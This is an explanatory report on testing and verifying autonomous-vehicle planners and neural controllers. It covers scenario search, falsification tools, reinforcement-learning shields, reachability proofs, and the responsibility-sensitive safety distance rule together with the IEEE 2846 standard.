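A violent crash that happens under both settings scores badly on the first objective. The second objective favours small corrections, which are less likely to disturb the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

*Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) favours avoidable crashes without running each scenario twice. It prefers collisions with a low relative speed and a small area of contact, because slightly different braking or steering would have prevented them. This takes less computation, but it gives engineers no alternative setting to examine.

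### Turning traffic into numbers

To describe traffic in numbers, engineers first fix the general situation and leave some of its details open. Luo and colleagues used two situations with left-hand traffic, overtaking a car and turning right at an intersection. The overtaking situation has 15 open numbers. Eleven of them describe the vehicles:

| Vehicle | Starting position (m) | Starting speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
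|---|---|---|---|
| Subject vehicle | 5 to 25 | 5 to 16 | not varied |
| Car to overtake | 45 to 65 | 4 to 16 | 0 to 3 |
| Car coming from behind | 0 to 20 | 4 to 16 | 0 to 3 |
| Oncoming car | 40 to 90 | 4 to 16 | 0 to 3 |

The other four numbers are the position of a traffic light and the lengths of its green, yellow and red phases. Every test must start with a safe distance between the vehicles, which rules out scenarios where a collision is unavoidable from the start.

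Luo and colleagues studied which requirements the planner breaks together, because a crash while speeding may have a different cause from a crash in the wrong lane. They used seven requirements: avoiding impossible steering, keeping a safe distance from other objects, obeying the speed limit, stopping at red lights, staying in the correct lane, limiting changes in speed, and limiting changes in acceleration. Each requirement is either kept or broken, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

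The fitness function, which scores each candidate, depends on the combination the search is currently targeting. Each requirement has a measurable quantity, such as the smallest distance to any other object during the drive. A smaller distance scores better if the target combination includes a violation of the safe distance, and a larger one scores better if the combination requires the car to keep its distance. The search treats the seven quantities as separate objectives, so it doesn't have to add quantities with different units, such as metres and metres per second.

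The method, EMOOD, works in rounds:

1. Choose a target combination, starting with the one in which the planner breaks all seven requirements.
2. Create 50 random scenarios and simulate them.
3. Improve them with NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm for problems with many objectives, until a scenario shows the target combination or the round has used up its budget.
4. Record every combination that appeared along the way.
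5. Choose a new target that is both serious and likely to occur. A combination counts as more likely if the search has already found a similar one with more violations.

Luo and colleagues gave each method 20,000 simulated scenarios per run and repeated every run ten times. The table shows the average number of combinations found.

| Method | Overtaking | Turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 11.8 | 21.2 |
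| Guided search with one fixed target | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Guided search with targets in order of seriousness | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

For the right turn, guided search with a fixed target was barely better than random search, and most of the improvement came from changing the target. Random search did worse in the overtaking situation, which has more free parameters. It was especially poor at finding serious failures there, averaging 0.1 of the 32 most serious combinations per run, while EMOOD averaged 1.9. Over all ten runs, EMOOD found 42 of the 128 combinations for overtaking and 41 for turning. Some of the others may be impossible, but the search cannot show which.

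Simulation used almost all of the computing time. EMOOD took nearly 15 hours on the overtaking tests, running 30 simulations in parallel, and the search itself accounted for only about 11 minutes of that. Random testing took longer, almost 17 hours, because fewer of its scenarios led to a collision, which ends a simulation early.

### From a failing scenario to a repair

One right turn shows how engineers can use such a result. The subject vehicle accelerated towards the intersection and reached 16.82 m/s, slightly above the 16.67 m/s limit. It then met a car crossing from the left, braked hard and turned more sharply than its curvature limit allowed. It had slowed to 0.56 m/s when a car from the right hit it.

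Luo and colleagues suspected that the planner was not sensitive enough to the speed limit, so they added a penalty for paths that exceed it and ran the same scenario again. This time the car reached only 15.9 m/s, moved into a different lane until the second car had passed, and broke none of the seven requirements. This result shows that the collision was avoidable. It is weaker evidence that speeding caused the collision, because the car had exceeded the limit by less than one percent and the new penalty also changed its approach and its choice of lane.

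When a scenario with several vehicles and a traffic light ends in a crash, many of its details may have nothing to do with the crash. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) developed a method that reduces a scenario to the smallest version that still produces the same failure. If the crash still occurs without an oncoming car, for example, engineers can leave that car out of their investigation.

Weights that prevent one collision may not prevent others, a problem known as overfitting. The NII team therefore extended the combined search so that each candidate contains several scenarios and a single set of alternative weights, which must reduce the danger in all of them. Calò, Liu and colleagues also concluded that no setting is best everywhere. Their project produced a version of the planner that changes its own weights while driving, based on the surroundings it observes. Such a planner can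 suit more situations, but engineers must also test its rules for changing the weights.

### Checking what the tests have exercised

Even when a search finds no avoidable collision, engineers need to know how much of the planner's behaviour they have tested. Laurent and colleagues proposed a minimum standard. For each weight in the planner, changing that weight should alter the path in at least one test. Otherwise, engineers have no evidence from the tests that the weight matters.

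The researchers multiplied each of the six weights in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10, which gave 42 altered planners, and ran each one through ten scenarios. Every weight affected the path in at least one scenario, but only four affected the car's smallest distance to other objects or its highest acceleration. The scenario in which the car drove straight ahead with an oncoming car in another lane tested none of the weights. The speed penalty mattered in only one scenario, where two objects crossed closely in front of the car. A search algorithm had found that scenario, while the researchers had written the other nine by hand. They had not yet tested whether a set of scenarios that covers more weights also finds more faults.

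*Targeting Patterns of Driving Characteristics in Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), by Arcaini, Xiao-Yi Zhang and Ishikawa, describes a search based directly on how the car moves. The search rewards scenarios in which a chosen feature, such as strong acceleration or sharp steering, lasts as long as possible. It can also look for two features together or in sequence. At an intersection, it found a scenario in which Mazda's planner accelerated strongly while steering sharply, and another in which it accelerated strongly after heavy braking. According to the National Institute of Informatics, this happened only when other cars entered the intersection at very specific moments, which a human tester would find hard to arrange. Because the search doesn't produce only near-crashes, engineers can also inspect unusual decisions in ordinary traffic.

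### Where simulation misleads

In the simulator that Laurent and colleagues used, other vehicles follow fixed paths and do not react to the subject vehicle. A human driver in one of those vehicles might brake and prevent a simulated crash, or swerve and cause one that does not appear in the simulation. Fixed paths also make it easier for a new planner setting to avoid a collision merely by changing the subject vehicle's timing. None of the 15 numbers in the overtaking situation represents a sensor error, so those tests do not show what the planner does when it has wrong information about the scene. People also choose the general situation beforehand, so a search confined to overtaking cannot find a fault that appears only at a roundabout.

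*ICSFuzz* (2024) reports that simulators' collision detectors sometimes miss a crash. In a search for avoidable collisions, a missed crash could hide a failure of the original planner or make a useless remedy look successful. Simulation results can also be noisy. *Targeting failures with scenario generation* (Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) reduces the noise without repeating simulations, by averaging each result with those of similar scenarios. Averaging works only if small changes in a scenario have small effects, which is doubtful close to the boundary between a crash and a near miss.

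Arcaini has since worked on other driving software and on the simulators themselves. He and Ahmet Cetinkaya built CRAG, which generates roads for testing lane-keeping systems. In the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), CRAG covered the widest range of behaviour for both systems under test, although all the roads were flat and the weather was always sunny. The dblp publication list *Paolo Arcaini* includes MultiDrive (2025), which connects two-dimensional and three-dimensional driving simulators, and a 2026 study of how variations in the vehicle affect safety.

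Another Japanese group, which includes researchers at the University of Tokyo and the self-driving software company TIER IV, has questioned the common practice of judging scenarios mainly by how close they come to a collision. Their paper, *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), argues that this concentrates testing on scenarios that are already nearly crashes. Their method searches first for conflicts between road users and then for collisions.

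## Neural-network controllers: testing them and restricting their actions

When Mazda's planner fails, engineers can adjust six weights, and they know what each one penalises. A neural network in the same role has thousands of weights, and none corresponds to speeding or hard braking. Researchers in or associated with ERATO MMSD therefore searched for failures using measurements from inside the network. They also tried to restrict the actions a network can take while it learns.

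A companion project, CyPhAI, studied the same kind of system. Kohei Suenaga of Kyoto University led it from fiscal 2020 to 2025 under CREST, another JST funding programme, according to JST's *AI集約的サイバーフィジカルシステムの形式的解析設計手法*. CyPhAI's website lists Masako Kishida of NII as the other Japanese team leader and Thao Dang of the French research organisation CNRS as head of the French teams.

### A network in the control loop

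A controller works in a closed loop with a plant, the engineers' word for the physical process under control. In adaptive cruise control, the controller reads the car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, then outputs an acceleration. Each command therefore affects all its later readings.

A conventional cruise controller uses a simple model of the two cars to predict their motion over a short period and picks the best acceleration. A neural controller replaces this calculation with a network that takes in the same kind of measurements and outputs an acceleration, while the rest of the loop stays the same. Engineers can train the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls when the gap drops below the safe distance and rises as the car approaches the driver's set speed. The safe distance is only one factor in the reward, and nothing in the training guarantees that the finished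 controller will keep it.

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared conventional and neural-network controllers on nine systems, including cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. The study had no ERATO grant, but its co-author Zhenya Zhang had developed the bandit and tree-search methods with Hasuo. On 100 random inputs per system, the conventional controllers met the main safety requirement at least as well as the neural ones on seven systems. The neural controllers were safer on the other two, the steam condenser and a water tank, where the conventional controllers tended to overshoot their targets.

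Random inputs exposed few violations, so Song and colleagues turned to falsification, using the tools Breach and S-TaLiRo with two optimisation algorithms each. They ran 30 searches of up to 300 simulations for every combination. The table shows how many searches succeeded for two driving systems. The abbreviations stand for the reinforcement learning algorithms that produced the neural controllers.

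| Controller | Breach, Nelder-Mead | Breach, CMA-ES | S-TaLiRo, simulated annealing | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, conventional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
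| Lane keeping, A2C | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, SAC | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

Song and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that existing falsification tools are not effective enough for AI controllers. No search falsified the DDPG lane-keeping controller, but that may be because the controller is good. The other neural lane-keeping controllers were easy to falsify. With Nelder-Mead, Breach needed about 11 simulations on average for the PPO controller and about 75 for the conventional one.

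Better evidence comes from controllers in which one tool finds failures and another does not. For an engine's fuel controller trained with PPO, Breach with Nelder-Mead found a failure in all 30 searches, while S-TaLiRo found none in 60. For the conventional fuel controller, however, S-TaLiRo found a failure in 20 of 60 searches and Breach found none. The choice of tool therefore matters for both kinds of controller, as it did in ARCH-COMP.

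The study also tried hybrids that combine a conventional and a neural controller. The best approach overall was to switch between them according to the system's state, for instance using one to recover from a disturbance and the other to keep the error small afterwards. A hybrid for a chemical reactor still failed in up to 11 of 30 searches, although its neural controller never failed on its own. For the fuel system, choosing a controller at random every second led to failures in 29 and 30 of Breach's 30 searches, whereas choosing every tenth of a second led to none. The switching rule can therefore introduce faults. The simplex architecture deals with this by using a fallback controller that has been proved safe.

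### Measuring what the network has done

Ordinary falsification measures only the system's output. Two inputs that bring a car equally close to the vehicle ahead have the same robustness, even if one puts the network into a state that no earlier test had produced. In *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, including Hasuo and Arcaini, added a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the search has covered. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the method as the first falsification technique for neural controllers to be guided by coverage.

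Software testers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by counting a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold in some test. Researchers designed this measure for networks that classify single images, but a controller runs many times during one drive, and a fault may depend on the order of its outputs. FalsifAI therefore uses eight coverage criteria, most of which take time into account.

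Suppose a neuron puts out 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 at five successive control steps, and the threshold is 0.5.

- Instant coverage needs a single value above the threshold, so the third step covers the neuron.
- Timed coverage needs the output to stay above the threshold for a minimum time. If the minimum is three steps, this drive does not cover the neuron.
- Differential coverage needs a large enough change within a given interval. If the requirement is a rise of more than 0.4 in one step, the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 covers the neuron.

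Two of the eight criteria are met when the neuron is among the k most active, at one moment or for some time. Others are met when its activity falls, or when it rises or declines steadily.

Lyu (2023) explains in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the search has two loops. The outer loop generates new input signals and keeps those that increase coverage. The inner loop starts from these signals and searches nearby, using ordinary hill climbing on robustness. The plant can still be a black box, but the tester must be able to read the network's neurons during the simulation.

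Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on cruise control, engine fuel control and a power converter, with 18 networks and six specifications. It clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo. They also built a version that ignored the neurons and tried to cover the range of possible inputs evenly, and FalsifAI did not always beat it. Part of FalsifAI's advantage over the older tools therefore probably comes from searching more widely, which does not require access to the network.

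*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) saves effort in another way, by replacing the network with a synthesised program that approximates it and using this program to guide the search. The method's success rate was 83.5 percent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, a Python relative of S-TaLiRo, and it found violations 12.8 times faster.

Engineers can find a violation without learning how to repair the network. Lyu notes that they can use control theory to redesign a faulty module of a conventional controller, but have no reliable way to decide which of a neural controller's many decisions was wrong.

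### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield is a component that prevents a controller from taking actions that could lead to a forbidden state. It either gives the controller a list of permitted actions or replaces a dangerous action with a permitted one. Mohammed Alshiekh and five colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out which ones bring a reward, and on a physical machine some of these trials can cause damage.

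Engineers build a shield from a model with a finite number of states. They treat the model as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment then responds in the worst possible way. A simplified water tank shows the calculation. At each step the controller opens or closes the inlet valve. Opening it adds one level of water, and the environment then either drains one level or drains none. The tank must not overflow, and the example assumes that the water never falls below half.

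| Level now | Open, no drainage | Open, drainage | Close, no drainage | Close, drainage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half full | nearly full | half full | half full | half full |
| Nearly full | overflowing | nearly full | nearly full | half full |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Mark "overflowing" as unsafe.
2. Look for states in which every action might lead to an unsafe state, mark them as unsafe too, and repeat until nothing changes. Here there are none, because closing the valve is always safe.
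3. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that cannot lead to an unsafe state.

The resulting shield permits both actions when the tank is half full and only "close" when it is nearly full. Within those limits, the learner is free to find the best way to run the tank. If a single opening could add two levels, the shield would have to keep the valve closed even at half full, and the tank would be safe but useless. A shield therefore needs a model accurate enough that it rarely blocks harmless actions.

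### Learning the model during training

Engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they have no usable model, but they cannot build an ordinary shield without one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), which received ERATO funding, addresses this problem. Its system records what happens during training, learns an automaton (a model with states and transitions) from the records, and regularly rebuilds the shield from the latest automaton.

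The learning algorithm is a variant of RPNI, a method from the early 1990s. It first gives every recorded history its own state, which produces a tree. It then merges states whose recorded futures do not contradict each other, which lets it predict the results of untried actions.

Suppose the learner starts with the half-full tank but without the table above. It observes only its own actions, whether water drained out, and whether the tank overflowed. In its first attempt, it opens the valve twice without drainage, and the tank overflows. In its second, it closes the valve and then opens it, again without drainage, and the tank does not overflow. The state after "close" now looks like the starting state, because opening the valve once caused no overflow from either. If the algorithm merges the two states, the automaton predicts that "close, open, open" will overflow the tank. The shield then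 blocks the last opening, although the learner has never tried this sequence.

Errors in the automaton can make the shield permit a dangerous action or block a safe one. Before the first overflow, nothing in the records shows that a second opening is dangerous, so the shield permits it. If the learner opens the valve and then closes it while water drains out, the tank is half full again. But if the records don't show what happens next, the algorithm might wrongly merge this state with "nearly full", and the shield would then block a safe opening.

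Waga and colleagues made two changes to limit the second kind of error, because a shield that blocks too much prevents the learner from exploring. Their algorithm merges two states only if the records contain a long enough sequence common to both. In the tank example, requiring one common step would allow the correct merge and prevent the wrong one. The shield also permits any action whose result is unknown. This favours learning over safety, since the learner may have to experience a type of accident before the shield can prevent it.

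Waga and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation if the learned automaton defines a result for every sequence of actions possible in the real system and always predicts the correct output. The theorem does not apply if the automaton is wrong. They also argue that the shield becomes safe in the long run if the learner eventually tries all permitted actions and each training episode is long enough to reach every relevant state. Neither result limits the number of accidents during learning. Both assume that the same actions by the controller and the environment always have the same effect.

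Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with ordinary reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an earlier technique that keeps the learner away from areas where accidents have happened but does not merge similar situations. They used seven simulated tasks and trained 30 controllers with each method on each task. Dynamic shielding led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. In a car-racing game, it reduced the number of episodes in which the car left the road and spun endlessly by about 77 percent compared with ordinary learning and about 70 percent compared with safe padding.

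The improvement was much smaller in a task where a robot must cross a grid without touching the walls or another robot. Ordinary learning averaged 6,996 episodes with a collision, and dynamic shielding still averaged 5,623. That many accidents would be unacceptable with real vehicles, so the method suits training in simulation or on cheap, sturdy hardware.

The effect on the finished controllers varied. The table shows the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour for the three tasks where the methods differed. All three methods reached 100 percent on the other four.

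| Task | Ordinary learning | Safe padding | Dynamic shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up passengers on a grid | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Robot avoiding another robot | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Robot keeping to the sidewalk | 93% | 89% | 89% |

Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield sometimes blocked useful exploration in the two robot tasks. The shield also slows training. In a task where a car drives around a walled arena, training took about 14 minutes without a shield and 2 hours 48 minutes with one.

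Although the method needs no model of the system, people still have to decide what the shield can observe. In the racing game, a program uses the colours of certain pixels to give the shield a few facts, such as whether the car is on the road and whether the road ahead bends left. If these facts leave out something important, the shield receives the same input in different situations, and no amount of training data will let it distinguish them.

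### Driving manoeuvres with traffic rules

The Waterloo group applied logical rules to a more realistic driving task. *WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019), which ERATO partly funded, presents a software framework for learned motion planning. The group's automated car had already driven itself 100 kilometres using neural networks for perception and mostly conventional software for planning. WiseMove copies the layered structure of that software but replaces the planning layers with learned ones.

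At the lower level, separate networks carry out five manoeuvres: keeping the lane, stopping, waiting, following another car and changing lanes. At the upper level, another network chooses the next manoeuvre. Traffic rules are formulas in a form of linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of discrete steps. One of them is

G(in_intersection => intersection_is_clear)

G means "always", so the formula requires the intersection to be clear whenever the car is in it. The framework uses such formulas in three places:

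- A manoeuvre can have a precondition. The upper network cannot choose a lane change in an intersection, for example.
- A monitor checks the rules at every step of training. If the car breaks one, the episode ends with a large penalty.
- Before each choice, Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible continuations, checks them against the rules and picks the most promising manoeuvre.

The preconditions work like a simple shield because they remove options entirely. The penalties only make violations less attractive, and the tree search can miss a dangerous continuation.

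Lee and colleagues tested WiseMove in a simulated intersection with up to six other vehicles, where all traffic drives straight ahead and must stop before crossing. Adding rules to the training made the lower networks learn much faster. After 100,000 training steps, the network for waiting at the stop line succeeded in none of 100 episodes without the added rules and in about 94 with them. For lane keeping, the number rose from about 16 to 75.

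| Complete planner | Success | Rule violation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tree search | 89.7% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| With tree search | 98.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of tree search, because the first row averages ten separately trained upper networks, while the second uses a single network that already reached 92 percent without tree search. A planner that crashes in 1.4 percent of crossings is also far from ready for the road. Lee and colleagues present WiseMove as a tool for studying the trade-off between safety and performance and do not offer a safety proof.

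### Proofs about complete networks

Researchers can prove properties of a neural controller when they have the network's weights and exact equations for the system it controls. The usual method is reachability analysis. A tool starts with all initial states and calculates a set that contains every command the network could give in them. It then uses the equations to calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next command, and repeats the process. If no set of states includes a forbidden one, the controller is safe from every initial state for the period under study. To keep the calculation manageable, tools use sets slightly larger than the exact ones. The excess can grow with each step until a set includes forbidden states that the system would never reach, and the tool then returns "unknown".

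*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the ARCH-COMP category for neural controllers, in which five tools tackled 12 problems. One of the tools, CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved the requirement or found a violation in 21 of 23 test cases, although it needed a smaller set of initial states for one of them. The table shows some of CORA's results, with approximate parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

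| System | Hidden layers | Parameters | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 neurons | 1,800 | 5 s | proved in 3 s |
| Simple car model driving to a target | 1 of 500 | 3,500 | 10 s | proved in 8 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | 4,600 | 6 s | proved in 423 s |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 2 of 64 | 4,600 | 6 s | proved in 2 s |
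| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 3 of 64 | 9,300 | 5 s | proved in 30 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 68,000 | 40 s | unknown after 100 s |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The two robot controllers have the same layers, but the proof was about 200 times faster for the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers can therefore make a network easier to verify through training. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the sets CORA computed grew too large over the 40 seconds for it to prove anything.

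The cruise control proof applies to a fairly mild situation. The car ahead starts to brake when it is 79 to 100 metres away, and the car behind travels at about 30 metres per second. The required gap at that speed is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres, so the scenario begins with at least 27 metres to spare. The proof does not cover a car that cuts in at close range.

The network in this problem also receives five exact numbers, including the gap and the relative speed. A network that reads camera images has many thousands of inputs and often millions of parameters, and nobody has equations that describe how the next image will look. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that current methods cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications. Meanwhile, *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that learned controllers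 are widely used, often without any certification.

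## Keeping a safe distance: a rule with a proof

The ARCH-COMP proof about a neural cruise controller covers one network, and researchers must redo it for each new network. In responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), researchers leave the controller out of the proof. They state a rule for what a following car must do, then prove that any car that follows this rule will not hit the car ahead.

### Origins at Mobileye

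Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and doubted that test mileage could ever show an automated car to be safe enough. Human drivers in the United States cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

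No planner can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because on a road with several lanes the cars on all sides can close in on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal, that the car should never cause a crash. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and expressed it in five rules:

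1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something others give you, so do not take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The safety argument combines a lemma that there are no collisions if all road users follow the mathematical versions of these rules with the assumption that all road users do follow them.

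### The rule for following another car

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines an RSS rule as a pair of an RSS condition and a proper response. The condition is a statement about current positions and speeds, which a car can check immediately. The proper response is a way of driving, usually until the car stops. The rule must ensure that if the condition holds when the response starts, no collision happens while the car carries it out, so checking the condition is enough to establish that the response will be safe.

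In the simplest case, the subject vehicle follows another vehicle in a single lane and neither reverses. The proper response is to brake at a rate of b_min, after a response time of at most ρ. The RSS condition is that the gap exceeds the RSS distance:

max(0, v_r ρ + a_max ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a_max during the response time. Hasuo describes b_min as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and b_max is the front car's hardest emergency braking.

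*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which uses the RSS distance to define danger, sets ρ to 0.6 seconds and a_max, b_min and b_max to 5, 6 and 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the terms have these values:

| Term | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | distance the rear car covers during the response time at its present speed | 16.7 |
| a_max ρ²/2 | extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 0.9 |
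| (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2 b_min) | its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached | 78.9 |
| v_f²/(2 b_max) | braking distance of the front car, to be subtracted | 48.2 |
| Total | RSS distance | 48.3 |

The result is close to a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. This is no coincidence, since the value of b_min was chosen to match that rule. Other parameters give very different distances at the same speed:

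| Parameters | RSS distance |
|---|---|
| as above | 48 m |
| b_max of 10 instead of 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| response time of 1 second instead of 0.6 | 72 m |
| no limit on the front car's braking | 97 m |
| b_min of 3 instead of 6 m/s² | 127 m |

The last row shows what can happen if a parameter is wrong. Suppose the software assumes a b_min of 6 m/s² and keeps a gap of 48.3 metres, but the subject vehicle is on a slippery patch and can brake at only 3 m/s². If the car ahead makes an emergency stop on a dry patch, the subject vehicle can hit it at about 78 km/h.

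### Why the gap is large enough

The proof begins with the worst case the assumptions allow. The front car immediately brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a_max for the whole response time and then brakes at b_min. Any milder behaviour leaves more space between the cars.

The front car brakes harder than the rear car, because b_max is larger than b_min. So once the rear car is as fast as the front car, it stays at least as fast until it stops. The gap therefore either shrinks throughout, grows and then shrinks, or grows throughout. In each case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so checking those two moments is enough.

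The gap is positive at the start because it exceeds the RSS distance, which is never negative. If the gap is smallest at the end, the front car has already stopped. By the end, the rear car has traveled the distance given by the first three terms of the formula, and the front car has traveled the distance given by the fourth. The final gap is positive exactly when the initial gap exceeds the difference between these distances, as the RSS condition requires.

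This covers one braking manoeuvre, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole drive by induction. The car sets off only when its gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap remains safe. When the gap is about to become unsafe, the car starts the proper response, and the lemma rules out a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before setting off, and the same argument applies again.

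Hasuo generalises this to any list of RSS rules. A drive that complies with the list has no collisions. It complies if, at every moment, at least one RSS condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it started while that response's condition held.

### Gaps in the logical foundations

RSS is meant to provide mathematical guarantees, but in 2022 Hasuo found its logical foundations largely unexplored. Researchers did not agree on terms, and the original RSS paper had no name for the pair of condition and response.

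Hasuo also separated two requirements: a rule must keep the subject vehicle safe, and it must make the vehicle behave responsibly, so that others can rely on it. The five rules of the Mobileye paper matter to both, since the safety proof assumes that other vehicles follow them and the subject vehicle must follow them in return. But the five rules are informal, so the claim that a proper response respects them is not strictly a theorem. Even for the car-following case, Hasuo could offer only an informal argument.

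The existing safety proofs were written by hand, and people make mistakes in such proofs, especially in complicated traffic situations. Hasuo recommended theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof as a person develops it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses one of these, KeYmaera X, to prove that a model of RSS for motion along the lane avoids collisions and is optimal. The method also translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the safety proof. The ERATO project's own system, dFHL, can also show that a manoeuvre reaches its goal.

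The largest gap is coverage, because every traffic situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of situations. Hasuo argues that the work is still worthwhile because a proved rule never has to be proved again, and because even an incomplete set of rules protects a car in the situations they cover.

### Liability, measurement and protection on the road

The first application was assigning liability. After a crash, investigators can look for the participant who broke a rule. Hasuo considers this useful to manufacturers, who hesitate to sell automated cars while the limits of their liability are vague.

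RSS also provides a measure of safety, which is the gap minus the RSS distance. Like the robustness of a formula, this score is negative when the car violates the condition. With the parameters above, a gap of 30 metres scores about −18 at 100 km/h and about +18 at 30 km/h. Measured by the gap alone, the two situations would be equally safe.

Engineers could in principle prove that a particular car always complies with the rules, but its controller is usually too complex for such a proof. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative of using RSS to protect the car while it drives. In a simplex architecture, the decision module checks the RSS condition and the baseline controller carries out the proper response, so the advanced controller can remain a black box.

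The formula also applies to vehicles other than cars. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS distance to set the spacing between aircraft that fly one behind another in urban air corridors. It assumes that each aircraft can brake comfortably when the gap ahead of it becomes too small.

### RSS in standards

In 2019, a Chinese industry alliance approved a standard that takes its definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS, according to Mobileye. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also used RSS as the starting point for its standard 2846. Intel's Jack Weast led the group, as Tom's Hardware reported in *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*.

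IEEE 2846, the standard that appeared in April 2022, is more general than RSS. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. According to the working group's page (IEEE's *WG*), the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company can therefore comply with the standard without using the RSS formula, and compliance does not show that its car is safe.

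According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment to the standard published that month, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. A separate guide from April 2025, IEEE 3321, helps companies apply the standard, including how to choose and justify values for the assumptions. The group had eight voting members in May 2026, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora but not Intel or Mobileye.

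### Uncertain brakes and roads

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when nobody knows the parameters exactly. Intel funded the work, and Weast was an Intel engineer. They point out that a car loses braking power on a downhill slope and in a bend, where the tyres need some of their grip for steering. Brakes fade when they overheat. The car ahead may have better tyres than expected, or it may be on cleared road while the car behind is on ice.

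They also found a case that the original formula does not cover. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Suppose that both travel at 100 km/h, the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², with the other parameters as before. The rear car would stop in a much shorter distance, so the formula gives an RSS distance of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating during the first 0.6 seconds and comes 1.6 metres closer, then another 3.6 metres before its speed falls to that of the front car. With a gap of less than about 5.3 metres it would crash, even though its calculated stopping point is behind that of the front car. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases.

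Uncertainty about friction is harder to correct for. The table shows some of their results for two cars at 90 km/h with a response time of 0.5 seconds. Braking is in g (about 9.8 m/s²), and each distance is the worst case over the given ranges.

| Hardest braking of the front car | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1.0 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.05–0.1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 9 m | 68 m | 664 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 41 m | 100 m | 695 m |
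| over 1 g | 72 m | 132 m | 727 m |

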